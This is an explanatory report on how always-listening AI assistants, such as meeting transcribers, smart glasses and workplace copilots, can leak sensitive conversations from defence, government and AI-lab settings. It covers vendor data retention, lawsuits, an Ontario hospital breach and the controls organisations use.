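# Always-listening AI assistants as a leakage channel in sensitive organisations

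## What always-listening assistants are and what counts as a leak

An always-listening AI assistant is a device or program that captures speech, and sometimes images, over long periods so that an AI model can transcribe, summarise or act on it. Examples include software that takes notes on video calls, glasses and pendants that answer spoken questions, and the assistants that software companies now sell with their mail and word-processing programs. Most of these products send what they capture to the maker's servers. Many employers can accept that, but a defence ministry, a military contractor or a laboratory that builds the most capable AI models has more to lose, and security officers in these organisations wrote many of their rules with phones, fitness trackers and headsets in mind.

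An ordinary project meeting might have four people around a table and two more on a Microsoft Teams call. One of the remote participants uses Otter, a program that joins the call and transcribes what everyone says. An engineer at the table wears Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which contain microphones, a camera and a voice assistant. The organiser has switched on transcription in Teams so that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can summarise the discussion for a colleague on leave.

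By the end of the hour, at least three outside companies hold some of that meeting. Otter has the whole conversation. Its listing in Slack's *Data retention policy* shows that it hosts data in the cloud in the United States and uses sub-processors (other firms that handle data on its behalf), and gives no fixed date for deletion. Otter's privacy policy, as quoted by its rival Char, allows the company to train its technology on de-identified recordings and on transcripts that may contain personal information. Meta has a smaller part of the meeting, because when the engineer said "Hey Meta" to set a reminder, the glasses recorded the request and whatever colleagues were saying in the background. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores such recordings by default for up to a year, and trained reviewers listen to some of them with the pitch of the voice altered.

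Microsoft holds the Teams transcript and Copilot's summary, although the employer has a contract that governs both. Copilot also passes text to a large language model. Microsoft runs OpenAI models on its own Azure cloud service and also uses Anthropic's models, so Anthropic may be a fourth company in the chain. People in the meeting who use none of these tools have no account with Otter or Meta, but those companies still hold their words. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* describes a lawsuit against Fireflies, another transcription company, by a woman who had never opened an account with it. She alleges that Fireflies made a voiceprint of her when she joined a meeting at an Illinois non-profit.

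### The three kinds of tool

A meeting transcriber records a call or conversation and produces a transcript and summary. Some transcribers send a bot that joins the call as a participant, so the others can see it in the participant list and the host can remove it. Bot-free transcribers capture the sound on the user's own computer instead. JotMe's *Privacy and your data* presents this as convenient because the program does not appear in the participant list and does not need an administrator to install anything into Zoom, Teams or Google Meet. This is a problem for security officers because the host has no bot to remove.

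Whose contract covers the transcriber also matters. The University of Pennsylvania allows staff to use assistants that run inside meeting platforms it manages, such as Copilot in Teams, but not stand-alone products such as Otter, Read.ai and tl;dv. It excludes these because their vendors may store meeting content without the contractual protections the university has negotiated, and because it has not assessed their security.

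A wearable assistant is a pair of glasses, a pendant, a pin, earbuds or a clip-on recorder that sends what it hears or sees to an AI model. It works with or without a call, so settings in the meeting software cannot control it. The Associated Press warned in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (ABC News, 2026) that when someone brings a personal notetaking device, the other attendees would not necessarily know about the recording. Some organisations have responded by restricting the devices themselves, as the US Air Force did with its ban on smart glasses.

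A workplace copilot is an AI assistant inside office software that can read a user's mail, files, chats and meetings. When a user types a request, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the organisation's data for relevant content, adds it to the request, sends both to a language model, then checks the answer and returns it. Microsoft limits the search to material that the user already has permission to open. A copilot does not need its own microphone to draw on a conversation, because it can use the transcript once Teams has produced one. An employee who can open the transcript can ask the copilot about it months later.

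### When a tool captures and where it processes

Glasses and smart speakers usually wait for a wake word, a set phrase such as "Hey Meta", so the microphone has to run all the time. A small program on the device compares the incoming sound with the phrase and discards what does not match. A match starts the recording that goes to the vendor. According to Meta's notice, some commands work without the phrase, a touchpad press can replace it, and Meta also stores recordings from accidental activations. If its systems recognise an activation as accidental, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of doing so. Accidental recordings that the systems miss would presumably fall under the ordinary one-year limit.

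Meeting transcribers and clip-on recorders capture continuously, recording everything from when someone starts them until someone stops them. Human minutes leave out most of a meeting, but a transcript keeps offhand remarks, jokes and statements that the speaker corrected a moment later. PYMNTS gives this as a reason company lawyers have begun removing these tools from meetings. Continuous capture sends out far more than wake-word capture. However, it is harder to reconstruct what a wake-word device captured, since people in the room may not know which sentence the smart glasses picked up. The difference matters less where people discuss secrets, because both kinds of capture put a live microphone in the room.

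The other technical distinction is between processing on the device and processing in the cloud, meaning on a vendor's servers. Brown University's *Transcribe Data Handling (Level 2)* describes a transcription tool for researchers in which the choice of speech model determines whether a third party gets access to the audio. If the user picks Whisper, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, the audio is processed on computers that Brown manages and no recording goes to a third party. If the user picks Google's Gemini, Google's service needs access to the audio file, although Google commits not to retain it or train on it.

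Brown's Whisper option runs on the university's own servers, a middle case between a user's laptop and a vendor's cloud. Buyers need to ask where each step happens, because a product can capture sound on a laptop and transcribe it elsewhere. It can also transcribe on the laptop and send only the text away for a summary, which protects the speaker's voice but still discloses what was said. Even a tool that does everything locally leaves a recording on a device that its owner may carry out of the building.

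### Four routes by which data leaves

A flow of data counts as a leak if the recipient isn't approved to hold that information. A transcript on Microsoft's servers may be acceptable if it records a sales meeting but a serious incident if it describes a missile design. US security staff call it a spill when protected information turns up on a system that isn't approved for it. With always-listening assistants, information can reach an unapproved system by design, through a default setting, by mistake, or through an attack.

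A leak by design happens when the product works as intended. For example, Copilot Chat, the conversational part of Microsoft's assistant, can search the web to improve an answer. To do that, it sends a few words drawn from the user's prompt to Bing, which Microsoft runs separately and under different data-handling terms from those that cover the prompt. Microsoft does not link the search to the user's account or organisation, which reduces the harm considerably. But if those words include the name of an unannounced project, the name has still gone to a service outside the terms that protect the rest of the conversation.

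The default route opens when a customer leaves a vendor's chosen setting unchanged. On 7 January 2026 Microsoft switched on Anthropic's models for most of its commercial customers, after showing administrators the new control for a month. It left them off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the UK, and did not offer them in its US government clouds. For other customers, if the administrator did nothing, Anthropic joined the firms that may process employees' prompts. Microsoft has a separate setting for Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which an administrator who checked the first could easily miss. It is on by default for European and UK customers whose tenant (their own separated area of Microsoft's cloud) dates from after 25 March 2026.

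Mistakes by users or administrators are a more familiar cause of leaks. In 2024, according to the OECD's *AI Meeting Assistants Leak Confidential Business Conversations* (2024), transcription tools including Otter and Zoom's AI Companion automatically sent people the confidential discussion that took place after a meeting had ended, and a potential deal collapsed. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a public record of AI incidents, attributes this partly to users misunderstanding the tools. This case is close to the default route, because the software sent the discussion automatically and the user's error was forgetting that it would. Similarly, a former doctor's transcriber joined a clinical meeting at an Ontario hospital.

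Security teams are most familiar with leaks caused by attacks. In August 2026 a researcher known as BobDaHacker published a flaw in tl;dv, a transcriber with more than two million users. Heaton reports in *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (2026) that anyone with a free account could query the records of every customer's meetings. The researcher counted 181,874 meetings, including government meetings from 23 countries. tl;dv replied that the flaw exposed only metadata, such as email addresses and meeting links, and no recordings or transcripts. Heaton agrees, but the links included working codes for calls in progress, and the researcher used them to enter two live meetings, one with more than 150 participants. The company also says it fixed the flaw immediately, but according to Heaton it was reported in January and still open in July.

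Attackers can obtain a product's data by breaking into one of the vendor's suppliers. In November 2026 Notion, which makes note-taking and workplace software, warned customers about a breach at its supplier Fireworks AI. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruders reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces and could not have tied most of them to a customer. The attack relied on a data flow that was part of the service's design, since Notion sent the transcripts to Fireworks.

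Rules against spying are designed to detect hostile intent or its traces, such as a hidden microphone, a stolen password or an employee who copies files at night. A colleague's smart glasses show none of these signs, because the owner bought them openly and they send ordinary encrypted traffic to a well-known company. Rules against carelessness are designed to make people stop and think before they attach a file or talk on a train, so they depend on someone deciding to share something. In a leak by design there may be no such decision, and an employee can follow every rule and still send a colleague's words to an outside firm.

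Defaults can also change after an organisation approves a device, so the approval can go out of date without anyone there acting. Until April 2025, owners of Meta's glasses could stop the company from storing their voice recordings. Meta then emailed them to say that this option was no longer available, but that they could delete recordings or turn off "Hey Meta" (MacRumors, 2025). Owners in the EU kept the choice, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*. If a US employer had allowed the glasses on condition that storage stayed off, its staff could no longer have met that condition.

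### What the rules protect

In defence and government, the strictest rules cover classified information, whose disclosure a government has formally judged harmful to national security. The United States marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether officials expect disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. Law or policy also requires agencies and contractors to protect some information that is not classified, known as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Export-controlled technical data is an example. CUI matters a great deal for AI assistants because people handle it in ordinary offices and on calls, without having to hand in their phones.

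Some classified information is restricted beyond its classification level. Sensitive compartmented information concerns intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes often concern weapons. Both are open only to people whom the responsible officials have specifically approved, and a clearance alone is not enough. Classified information outside these two categories is called collateral information.

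A secure space is a room or building that has been formally approved, or accredited, for storing, handling or discussing classified information. Compartmented intelligence requires a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and special access programmes require a special access programme facility (SAPF). Both have stricter rules than the spaces approved for collateral information. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) requires a SCIF to protect against unauthorised entry, accidental observation or disclosure, and "compromising emanations", which are stray signals from equipment that can reveal what it is processing.

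An accrediting official weighs the threats and weaknesses of each proposed SCIF, and may accept an alternative to a standard measure or require an additional one. According to the same specifications, a manufacturer's claim that its ready-made room needs no modification may be inaccurate. A SAPF can also be accredited as a SCIF if its paperwork is complete, and if a room serves as both, the stricter requirement applies. So a device allowed in one room may be prohibited in another that holds information at the same level.

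AI labs also have secrets, but unless a lab does government work, no official marks its documents or accredits its meeting rooms, and the company decides for itself what to guard. Its most valuable file is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that let anyone who copies them run the model. Labs also guard their training methods and unreleased results. Outside researchers have proposed security levels for AI labs that focus mainly on theft of the weights. A microphone is a poor way to steal weights because the files are far too large to read aloud, though it could help a thief indirectly by picking up a password or the name of a server. Methods and results are far more exposed, since a researcher can reveal the idea behind an expensive experiment in one sentence to a colleague.

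### How common the tools are

Estimates of how common meeting transcribers are vary widely, mostly because the surveys covered different people and questions. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports that the law firm Kolmogorov Law surveyed 500 employed US adults on 8 July 2026, and 33.4% of them reported an AI notetaker in their work meetings. A further 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. The firm has an interest in the subject, and the sample is small, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier survey in which a lower share, 19% of full-time workers, used AI to generate meeting notes. The two figures are compatible because one person's transcriber records everybody on the call. The highest figure, three in four professionals, comes from a 2025 survey of IT and business leaders by Fellow, which sells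 a notetaker, and is probably a poor guide to workers in general.

AI use of any kind is more widespread. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's finding for the second quarter of 2026 that 52% of US workers use AI in their role and 30% do so at least a few times a week. One in five did not know whether their organisation had adopted AI tools, which suggests that some staff may not know which assistants are approved.

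Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, passed 30 million paid seats in the financial year that ended in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026). In October, Microsoft gave no new total but said that daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026).

Wearables are less common but growing faster. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than double the number a year earlier, and over 80% of them came from Meta (Telecompaper, *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*, 2026). Another firm, Counterpoint, put the growth at 263% (Tang, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). Neither figure measures how many pairs are worn to work. Counterpoint also found that 96% of the glasses had no display,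 so a guard at the door can't rely on a display to spot them.

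## Tracing what a meeting transcriber sends out and keeping it out of calls

A meeting transcriber usually starts collecting data before anyone speaks. The user links it to a calendar, often with a one-click sign-in through their work account, and the vendor can then read the titles, times, guest lists and joining links of the user's meetings. In an organisation with secret projects, these details are already sensitive. If a contractor's propulsion engineers have a weekly call with one navy, an outsider can get a fair idea of what the contractor is selling from the calendar alone.

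### From the calendar to the training data

Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes what Otter can do once an employee grants it access with one click. It connects to that person's calendar, mail, Teams and chat. It joins all their meetings, even ones they have declined, and emails the other attendees on their behalf, which prompts some of them to sign up too. If an administrator later revokes the access, Otter keeps what it has already captured.

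Otter's bot joins the call as a participant and receives the same audio as everyone else. Plaintiffs suing the company allege that it also takes screenshots, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). If it does, slides shown in the meeting are sent out along with the speech.

Granola, a meeting transcriber, runs on the user's own computer instead of sending a bot into the call. PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* reports how the plaintiff in another lawsuit says it works. The program captures the user's voice from the microphone and everyone else's from the computer's audio output. It therefore works with practically any calling program, and encrypting the call does not prevent this, because Granola captures the sound after the computer has decrypted it. Wispr Flow (a different product from OpenAI's Whisper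 model) launched a Mac notetaker in August 2026 that also records calls without joining them, as Mangalam (2026) reported in *Wispr Flow launches an AI note-taker that works without joining calls*.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. The plaintiff suing Granola says the program sends the audio directly to an outside vendor, which transcribes it during the meeting. If so, a second company receives the conversation live, and someone who notices the program halfway through is too late to protect the first half.

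A transcript reveals much more when it names the speakers. Granola can take each speaker's display name from the meeting platform. Otherwise, it labels the user's speech separately from everyone else's and can guess from context who said what. The plaintiffs in the Otter case allege that Otter makes voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that let software recognise the same speaker in later meetings. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a similar claim against Fireflies over its Speaker Recognition function. Voiceprints could do particular harm in an intelligence agency, where they might link the cover name an officer uses on one call to the officer's real name on another.

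A large language model then condenses the transcript into a summary and a task list. The vendor may run that model itself or rent it from another firm, as Notion did with Fireworks AI, so the text can reach a company that never received the audio.

After transcribing a meeting, the product stores the results and often sends them out automatically. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) describes calls in which some employees leave, an assistant keeps recording what the others say about colleagues, and the assistant then emails the transcript to the whole team. Sharing can also continue long after the meeting. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, a Granola user can create a link that opens a meeting note to anyone who has it, and the recipient can then put questions to a chat assistant that draws on the transcript. If the user posts a note to Slack and later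 makes the note private, the summary stays in Slack.

Finally, the vendor may use what it has collected to improve its own models. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Otter asks users to tick a box that allows training on their meetings. The plaintiffs object that the company has never explained how it de-identifies the audio, according to NHPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025). Even perfect de-identification would do little for a security officer, because it hides who spoke but not what they said. The date of a missile test is just as secret without the name of the engineer who mentioned it. A model probably won't repeat a particular sentence from a meeting, but nobody can get that sentence back once the vendor has trained on it.

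### How small an hour of speech is

The sizes for one hour assume 16,000 two-byte measurements of the sound per second, which is common for speech recognisers, and speech at very roughly 150 words a minute.

| Form | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | 16,000 × 2 bytes × 3,600 seconds | about 115 MB |
| Compressed audio at 24 kbit/s | 3,000 bytes × 3,600 seconds | about 11 MB |
| Text | 150 words × 60 minutes = 9,000 words, at 5 to 6 bytes each | about 50 KB |

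The transcript is about 200 times smaller than the compressed audio and 2,300 times smaller than the raw audio. A team that meets for ten hours a week, fifty weeks a year, produces about 25 MB of transcripts, the size of 13 minutes of raw audio. Otter told reporters in 2025 that it had processed more than a billion meetings. A billion one-hour meetings would produce about 50 TB of transcripts, which would fit on a few hard drives.

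The text is also the easiest part for an outsider to use. One person would need more than twelve working weeks to listen to a team's 500 hours of meetings, but could search the transcripts for a project name in a second. Each line already carries the speaker's name, and a language model can read the whole year's transcripts and answer questions about them. The summary also picks out the decisions. Audio preserves hesitation, background conversation and the voice itself, which text loses, but these matter to fewer people.

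Transcription errors give only slight protection. *AI Governance Card* (Abiola, 2025), a rule for Maryland's state agencies on transcription tools, rates errors with acronyms and unfamiliar terms as highly likely, so a transcriber is likely to get code names wrong. But the errors are often recognisable, and the surrounding sentences usually show what the speaker meant.

### What the vendors keep

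A vendor that promises not to keep audio may therefore still keep the text, which is more useful. Granola states that it does not record or save audio, according to Barnes & Thornburg. It does keep the text, which users can search, share and ask questions about later. On its Free and Business plans, it also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless each user turns this off, and a Business plan administrator cannot do so for everyone at once. Turning the setting off has no effect on earlier data. According to Granola's privacy policy of 24 July 2026, as PPC Land describes it from the complaint, removing data from its AI systems would mean rebuilding them.

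Otter's policy, as quoted by ZwillGen, allows the company to keep data "as long as necessary" for its listed purposes, which include training Otter's AI. The plaintiffs argue that this lets Otter keep conversations indefinitely, since training has no natural end. Otter also lets staff review some recordings by hand. eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports that the company asks the user for permission to do so after the meeting and expects the user to have obtained the other participants' agreement.

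The transcription built into Microsoft Teams, by contrast, keeps the transcript in the customer's own Microsoft 365 environment. Google likewise treats meeting content in its paid Workspace service as the customer's data and, by its own account, does not train models on it outside the customer's organisation without permission. In both cases the content still reaches a large cloud company, under terms that the customer has to check, but the customer can find the file, delete it and set a date for its deletion. An organisation whose words end up in a stranger's Otter account cannot do this, as an Ontario hospital found in 2024.

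### A bot at hospital rounds

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario dated 27 October, describes this leak in unusual detail. A physician who left the hospital in June 2023 had used his personal email address, against hospital policy, for the group that held hepatology rounds, an online meeting where physicians discuss patients with liver disease. The hospital closed his work account when he left, but the organiser of the rounds did not remove his personal address from the invitation, so the meeting stayed in his private calendar for more than a year.

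In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device and gave it access to that calendar. On 23 September Otter's bot used the link to join the rounds and recorded them, though he did not attend. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients the physicians discussed. Nobody removed the bot. The hospital learned what had happened only because Otter emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation.

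The hospital cancelled the invitation to the bot and told everyone on the list to delete the email. Of the 65 people, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or had never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital, so the physician may not have been the only former colleague on the list. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. On 17 December 2024, twelve weeks after the rounds, the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the patients. The other two had died. It sent a letter to the estate trustee of one and placed a copy in the health record of the other, who had no known trustee.

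To prevent a repeat, the hospital blocked transcription tools such as Otter on its network, rewrote its IT policy and added AI to its privacy training. Neither the block nor the training would have stopped this leak. The bot almost certainly connected to the meeting platform from Otter's own servers, so it would not have crossed the hospital's firewall. The physician had left a year earlier and would not have received the new training, and the training they completed in 2021 and 2022 did not cover AI tools. The new policy's step of checking the participant list and removing AI tools before discussing patients might have prevented the leak.

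The commissioner's office focused on how the bot got in and what information Otter still held. It recommended that the hospital use a "lobby" for every virtual meeting about patients, where the host approves each participant by hand, and audit whether it removes departing staff from calendar invitations. It also told the hospital to ask Otter directly to delete the information, since the hospital was its custodian and should not have relied on the account holder. The letter gave the hospital until 27 January 2026 to report progress.

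In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa stresses that the software acted as the absent physician's agent, and that staff can easily use a familiar product even when their employer has approved another. She adds that Ontario's health privacy law sets a higher standard for de-identification than many vendors may apply. Removing names is not enough if someone could reasonably identify the patient from what remains. Similarly, a few technical details can identify a secret project even if nobody says its name.

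### The lawsuits against Otter and Granola

Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent* reports that when the first lawsuit appeared in August 2025, Otter replied that it "does not initiate recordings on its own" and that its users must obtain any permission they need. The Ontario case shows how little this can mean in practice. The physician started the process by linking his calendar, but he did not attend the meeting that Otter recorded.

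Justin Brewer, who brought that lawsuit, had no Otter account. He says he joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 without knowing that Otter would store and use what he said. The federal court in northern California combined his case with three others. On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the central claims to go ahead, as reported in MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The claims fall under federal and California wiretapping laws and the Illinois law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints.

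She dismissed the claims that Otter had broken into participants' computers, because the plaintiffs had not described a loss that the law recognises. O'Connell adds in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* that the invasion of privacy claims survived for only one plaintiff, who described a call with a medical provider. The others had called their conversations "sensitive" without giving enough detail. The plaintiffs may revise and refile most of the dismissed claims.

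Otter had argued that it cannot be an eavesdropper because it works for the person who invites it, much as a tape recorder does. Lee did not accept that argument at this early stage. The plaintiffs allege that Otter keeps conversations and uses them to develop its own products, and Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that this was enough for them to argue that the company is a third party. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, and nobody has yet proved that Otter did what the plaintiffs describe.

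Tarra Chamberlain, a Florida resident, sued Granola in the same court on 30 July 2026. Her case rests largely on the company's advertising, which told customers that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." She argues that participants cannot consent to the program if they cannot tell it is running. Granola offers a message in the meeting chat and a watermark on the user's video, but the user has to switch them on. The company had not answered the complaint when PPC Land and Barnes & Thornburg wrote about it in August. Its published materials leave customers responsible for deciding what notice or consent the law requires.

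Federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, and the Granola user has agreed. California requires everyone's consent. Chamberlain relies on an exception in the federal law for recordings made to commit a crime or a separate legal wrong. Barnes & Thornburg doubted that this would work, because the federal appeals court for the region requires a purpose beyond the recording itself. A day after the firm published its note, Lee found a similar argument plausible in the Otter case, according to O'Connell. Her ruling does not bind the judge in the Granola case, but it makes the federal claim look stronger than the firm suggested.

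The courts have been less receptive to claims about assistants built into office suites. In July 2026 the same court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed, and they could turn the features off. Someone in a call with another person's Otter bot has no such setting. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

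These cases depend on consent, which settles much less for a defence contractor or an AI lab. If everyone on a call agrees to Otter, the recording may be lawful in California, but a discussion of a controlled drawing is still on a server that nobody approved for it. A security officer should still ask much the same question about any transcriber as the court asked about Otter, which is whether the vendor keeps the conversation and uses it for its own purposes.

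### Keeping transcribers out of calls

The simplest control is to keep invitation lists up to date, which would have prevented the Ontario leak. Closing a departing employee's account does not remove their private address from a recurring meeting, so someone has to check whether each outside address on the invitation still belongs. Setting recurring meetings to expire after a few months forces the organiser to do this. Staff should also accept work invitations only at work addresses, which the hospital's policy already required and the physician ignored.

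With a lobby, a bot that joins as a participant has to wait until the host lets it in. So does a stranger with a working link, such as the ones the tl;dv flaw exposed. This control fails if the host admits everyone at once, which is tempting when thirty people are waiting. It also helps if the host ends the call for everyone instead of just leaving, because otherwise a bot can stay behind with whoever is still talking.

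Administrators can also prevent staff from connecting outside applications to their work calendars and mail. They should look for existing connections, since a new block may leave these in place, and then ask the vendor to delete the data it holds. The University of Waterloo's *Meeting Bots & AI Transcription Tools guidelines* warn that links in a transcriber's follow-up emails may ask the recipient to log in or grant access to a calendar, which is one way a single user's tool spreads through an organisation. These measures do not cover private calendars, so they depend on keeping personal addresses off invitation lists.

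Bans on transcribers work better if staff have something else to use. Staff adopt transcribers because taking notes is tedious, and some need captions or a transcript to follow a meeting. For this reason several public bodies have the same policy as the University of Pennsylvania, banning stand-alone transcribers but allowing the one built into their meeting software. The employer's contract with the software's vendor does not by itself make the built-in transcriber acceptable for controlled information.

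The Texas Workforce Commission's *Prohibition of Artificial Intelligence Meeting Assistants* (2025) takes the strictest approach. Mary York, director of the state agency's workforce development division, sent this letter to local workforce boards on 19 August 2025, and it took effect 30 days later. Boards have no discretion over the ban itself, and they must warn staff that the tools could introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to remove completely from computers. Maryland and Waterloo deal with the same products somewhat differently.

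| | Texas Workforce Commission | Maryland | University of Waterloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone transcribers | Banned for staff, with Read AI, Otter, Fireflies and Fathom as examples | Not allowed without a state review | Banned in meetings that the university hosts |
| Allowed instead | Recording built into Teams or Zoom | Gemini in Google Meet, Copilot in Teams | Transcription built into Teams |
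| Another person's transcriber | Staff must disable it as soon as they notice it | Staff must not let outsiders record or transcribe | The host removes it, bans it if it returns, and waits until only invited people are present |
| Confidential meetings | Same rule as other meetings | No recording at all, even with approved tools | Same rule as other meetings |

Maryland's rule seems the most useful model for a sensitive organisation because it covers the meeting as well as the tool. Abiola classes transcription as limited or minimal risk, which would be surprisingly lenient if the rule did not exclude confidential discussions, including those about IT security. He asks staff to decide each time whether to record, since a transcript can become a public record that the state must store and may have to release. Texas simply allows the built-in recorder. York's letter does not mention the AI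 summaries that often come with it. Zoom's AI Companion was among the tools in the OECD's 2024 report of leaked discussions.

For meetings that are sensitive but not classified, transcribing on the device avoids sending the audio to a vendor. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper has about 1.5 billion parameters and takes up roughly 3 GB, so a good laptop can run it. The later steps, including the summary, also have to run on the device.

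A simple test is to disconnect the laptop from every network and record a short conversation. If the transcript appears but the summary does not, another computer writes the summary. If both appear, the program can work offline, but it might still save data and send it after the laptop reconnects. An administrator therefore also needs to block the program's network access permanently or watch its traffic. The finished transcript needs the same protection as any other document about the meeting, and some organisations will prefer to delete the transcript and keep short approved minutes.

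### What the host cannot see

All these controls depend on someone seeing the recorder or managing the computer it runs on. Neither condition holds for a bot-free program on a visitor's laptop, a phone recording beside a remote participant's keyboard, or a clip-on recorder on their shirt. Texas tells staff to disable any assistant they become aware of, but they will not notice these. Maryland forbids outsiders to use their own recorders, which works if the outsiders are honest and remember that a recorder is running.

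An organisation can stop its staff from installing such programs on managed laptops, but they could still use them on their phones. In October 2026 an American advisory firm alleged that an employee had used an unapproved notetaking app to record confidential client meetings before she left for a competitor, according to Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes*. She was entitled to attend the meetings, so a meeting lobby would not have kept her out.

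The chance that someone in a meeting is running an unapproved recorder rises quickly with the number of participants. If each of 12 participants independently runs one 5% of the time, the chance that nobody is recording is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, so at least one recorder is running in about 46% of meetings. With four participants the figure is about 19%, and with twenty it is about 64%.

The 5% rate is an illustrative assumption. Assuming independence probably makes the result too high, because people who record tend to work together, so some meetings will have several recorders and more will have none. Still, an organisation would have to reduce the rate to about 0.4% per person, or one meeting in 235, before a 12-person call had less than a 5% chance of containing a recorder. If six of the 12 are outsiders, they alone leave a 26% chance even if the organisation stops all its staff from recording.

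Beyond that point the organisation can control only what people say. Waterloo tells its staff to assume that someone may be recording any meeting hosted elsewhere, keep to generalities, and continue the sensitive part through the university's own channels. The Michigan Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity's *E&T Internal Communication* (2025) sets a clearer limit. Staff may stay in a meeting where an outside partner uses an AI notetaker, but they may share only public information and should tell the organiser so. Michigan's rule depends on staff seeing the notetaker, so Waterloo's suits bot-free tools better. A defence contractor could combine the two by treating every call with outsiders as recorded and sharing only information that it would be willing to send to an unknown vendor. Other discussions need a room where the participants have left their own devices outside.

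## Tracing what a wearable assistant sends out and deciding where it may be worn

It is easy to ask people to leave their phones outside a meeting, but harder when the device is a pair of prescription glasses that someone needs to read the agenda, or a wristband that looks like a fitness tracker. Wearables also keep working in the corridor, the canteen and the car park, where nobody collects devices. To decide where staff may wear one, a security officer has to know what it sends out, when, and who can see the result.

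### Where the glasses send pictures and speech

Meta's glasses connect to the internet through the wearer's phone, where the Meta AI app forwards each request to Meta. The phone often uses the mobile network, in which case the request doesn't cross the employer's firewall. The data Meta receives depends on which function the wearer used.

According to Meta (2026), photos and videos that the wearer takes to keep stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them to the phone. They reach the company if the wearer shares them or has switched on cloud storage, in which case Meta holds them for 30 days. Cloud storage is optional, but Engadget reports that some functions need it, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice command.

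When a wearer asks about the surroundings, the glasses take a photo and send it to Meta for analysis. If an engineer asks for a translation of the label on a foreign component, for example, the photo shows the component and whatever lies next to it on the bench. Meta stores the photo, and contractors may look at it and label it to train Meta's models. The photo does not appear in the engineer's gallery, so the engineer has no copy there as a reminder. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reports that Meta AI can use the camera unless the owner turns off "Hey Meta".

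Meta says it filters this material to remove identifying information before people review it, but the filter appears to miss a good deal. *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* (Ticong, 2026) cites a BBC report that outsourced reviewers had come across deeply personal footage. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that describes workers in Kenya watching people change clothes and handle financial information. As with de-identified transcripts, the secrets remain, because a filter for personal details is not meant to blur a circuit board or a whiteboard.

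Speech can also reach Meta after the wearer has finished a request. By default, the microphone stays on for a short while so the wearer can ask a follow-up question without repeating "Hey Meta". Meta says the glasses will not react to speech that is not meant for them, but also that they record and process the audio if the wearer starts talking during that time. Someone who asks for the weather and then turns to a colleague may therefore send Meta the start of their conversation.

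### What the recording light shows

Meta's glasses have a white light on the front, the capture LED, which blinks when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the light stays off when an AI feature uses the camera, because people might stop noticing a light that came on too often. The exception is the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, which is designed to turn the light on whenever the camera is used.

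This is almost the opposite of what a security officer needs. The light blinks for a holiday photo that never leaves the glasses, but when the engineer asks a question, the glasses send a picture to Meta's servers without any signal to the people nearby. Biometric Update noticed the same gap in Meta's July 2026 announcement, which repeatedly ties the light to content captured "for your gallery".

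Live AI, a mode in which the assistant follows what the wearer sees and hears, may be an exception. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of answers for shop staff, says the light stays on throughout a live session. Meta's paper mentions no such exception, so a guard should not rely on it.

The capture LED also does not cover sound. A separate notification light near the right side of the frame changes colour for voice controls and calls, but the wearer can adjust its brightness, according to Meta's *Notification LED on AI glasses*. Meta's *How to use the status LED for Garmin workouts on AI glasses* describes a status light inside the frame, where normally only the wearer would see it.

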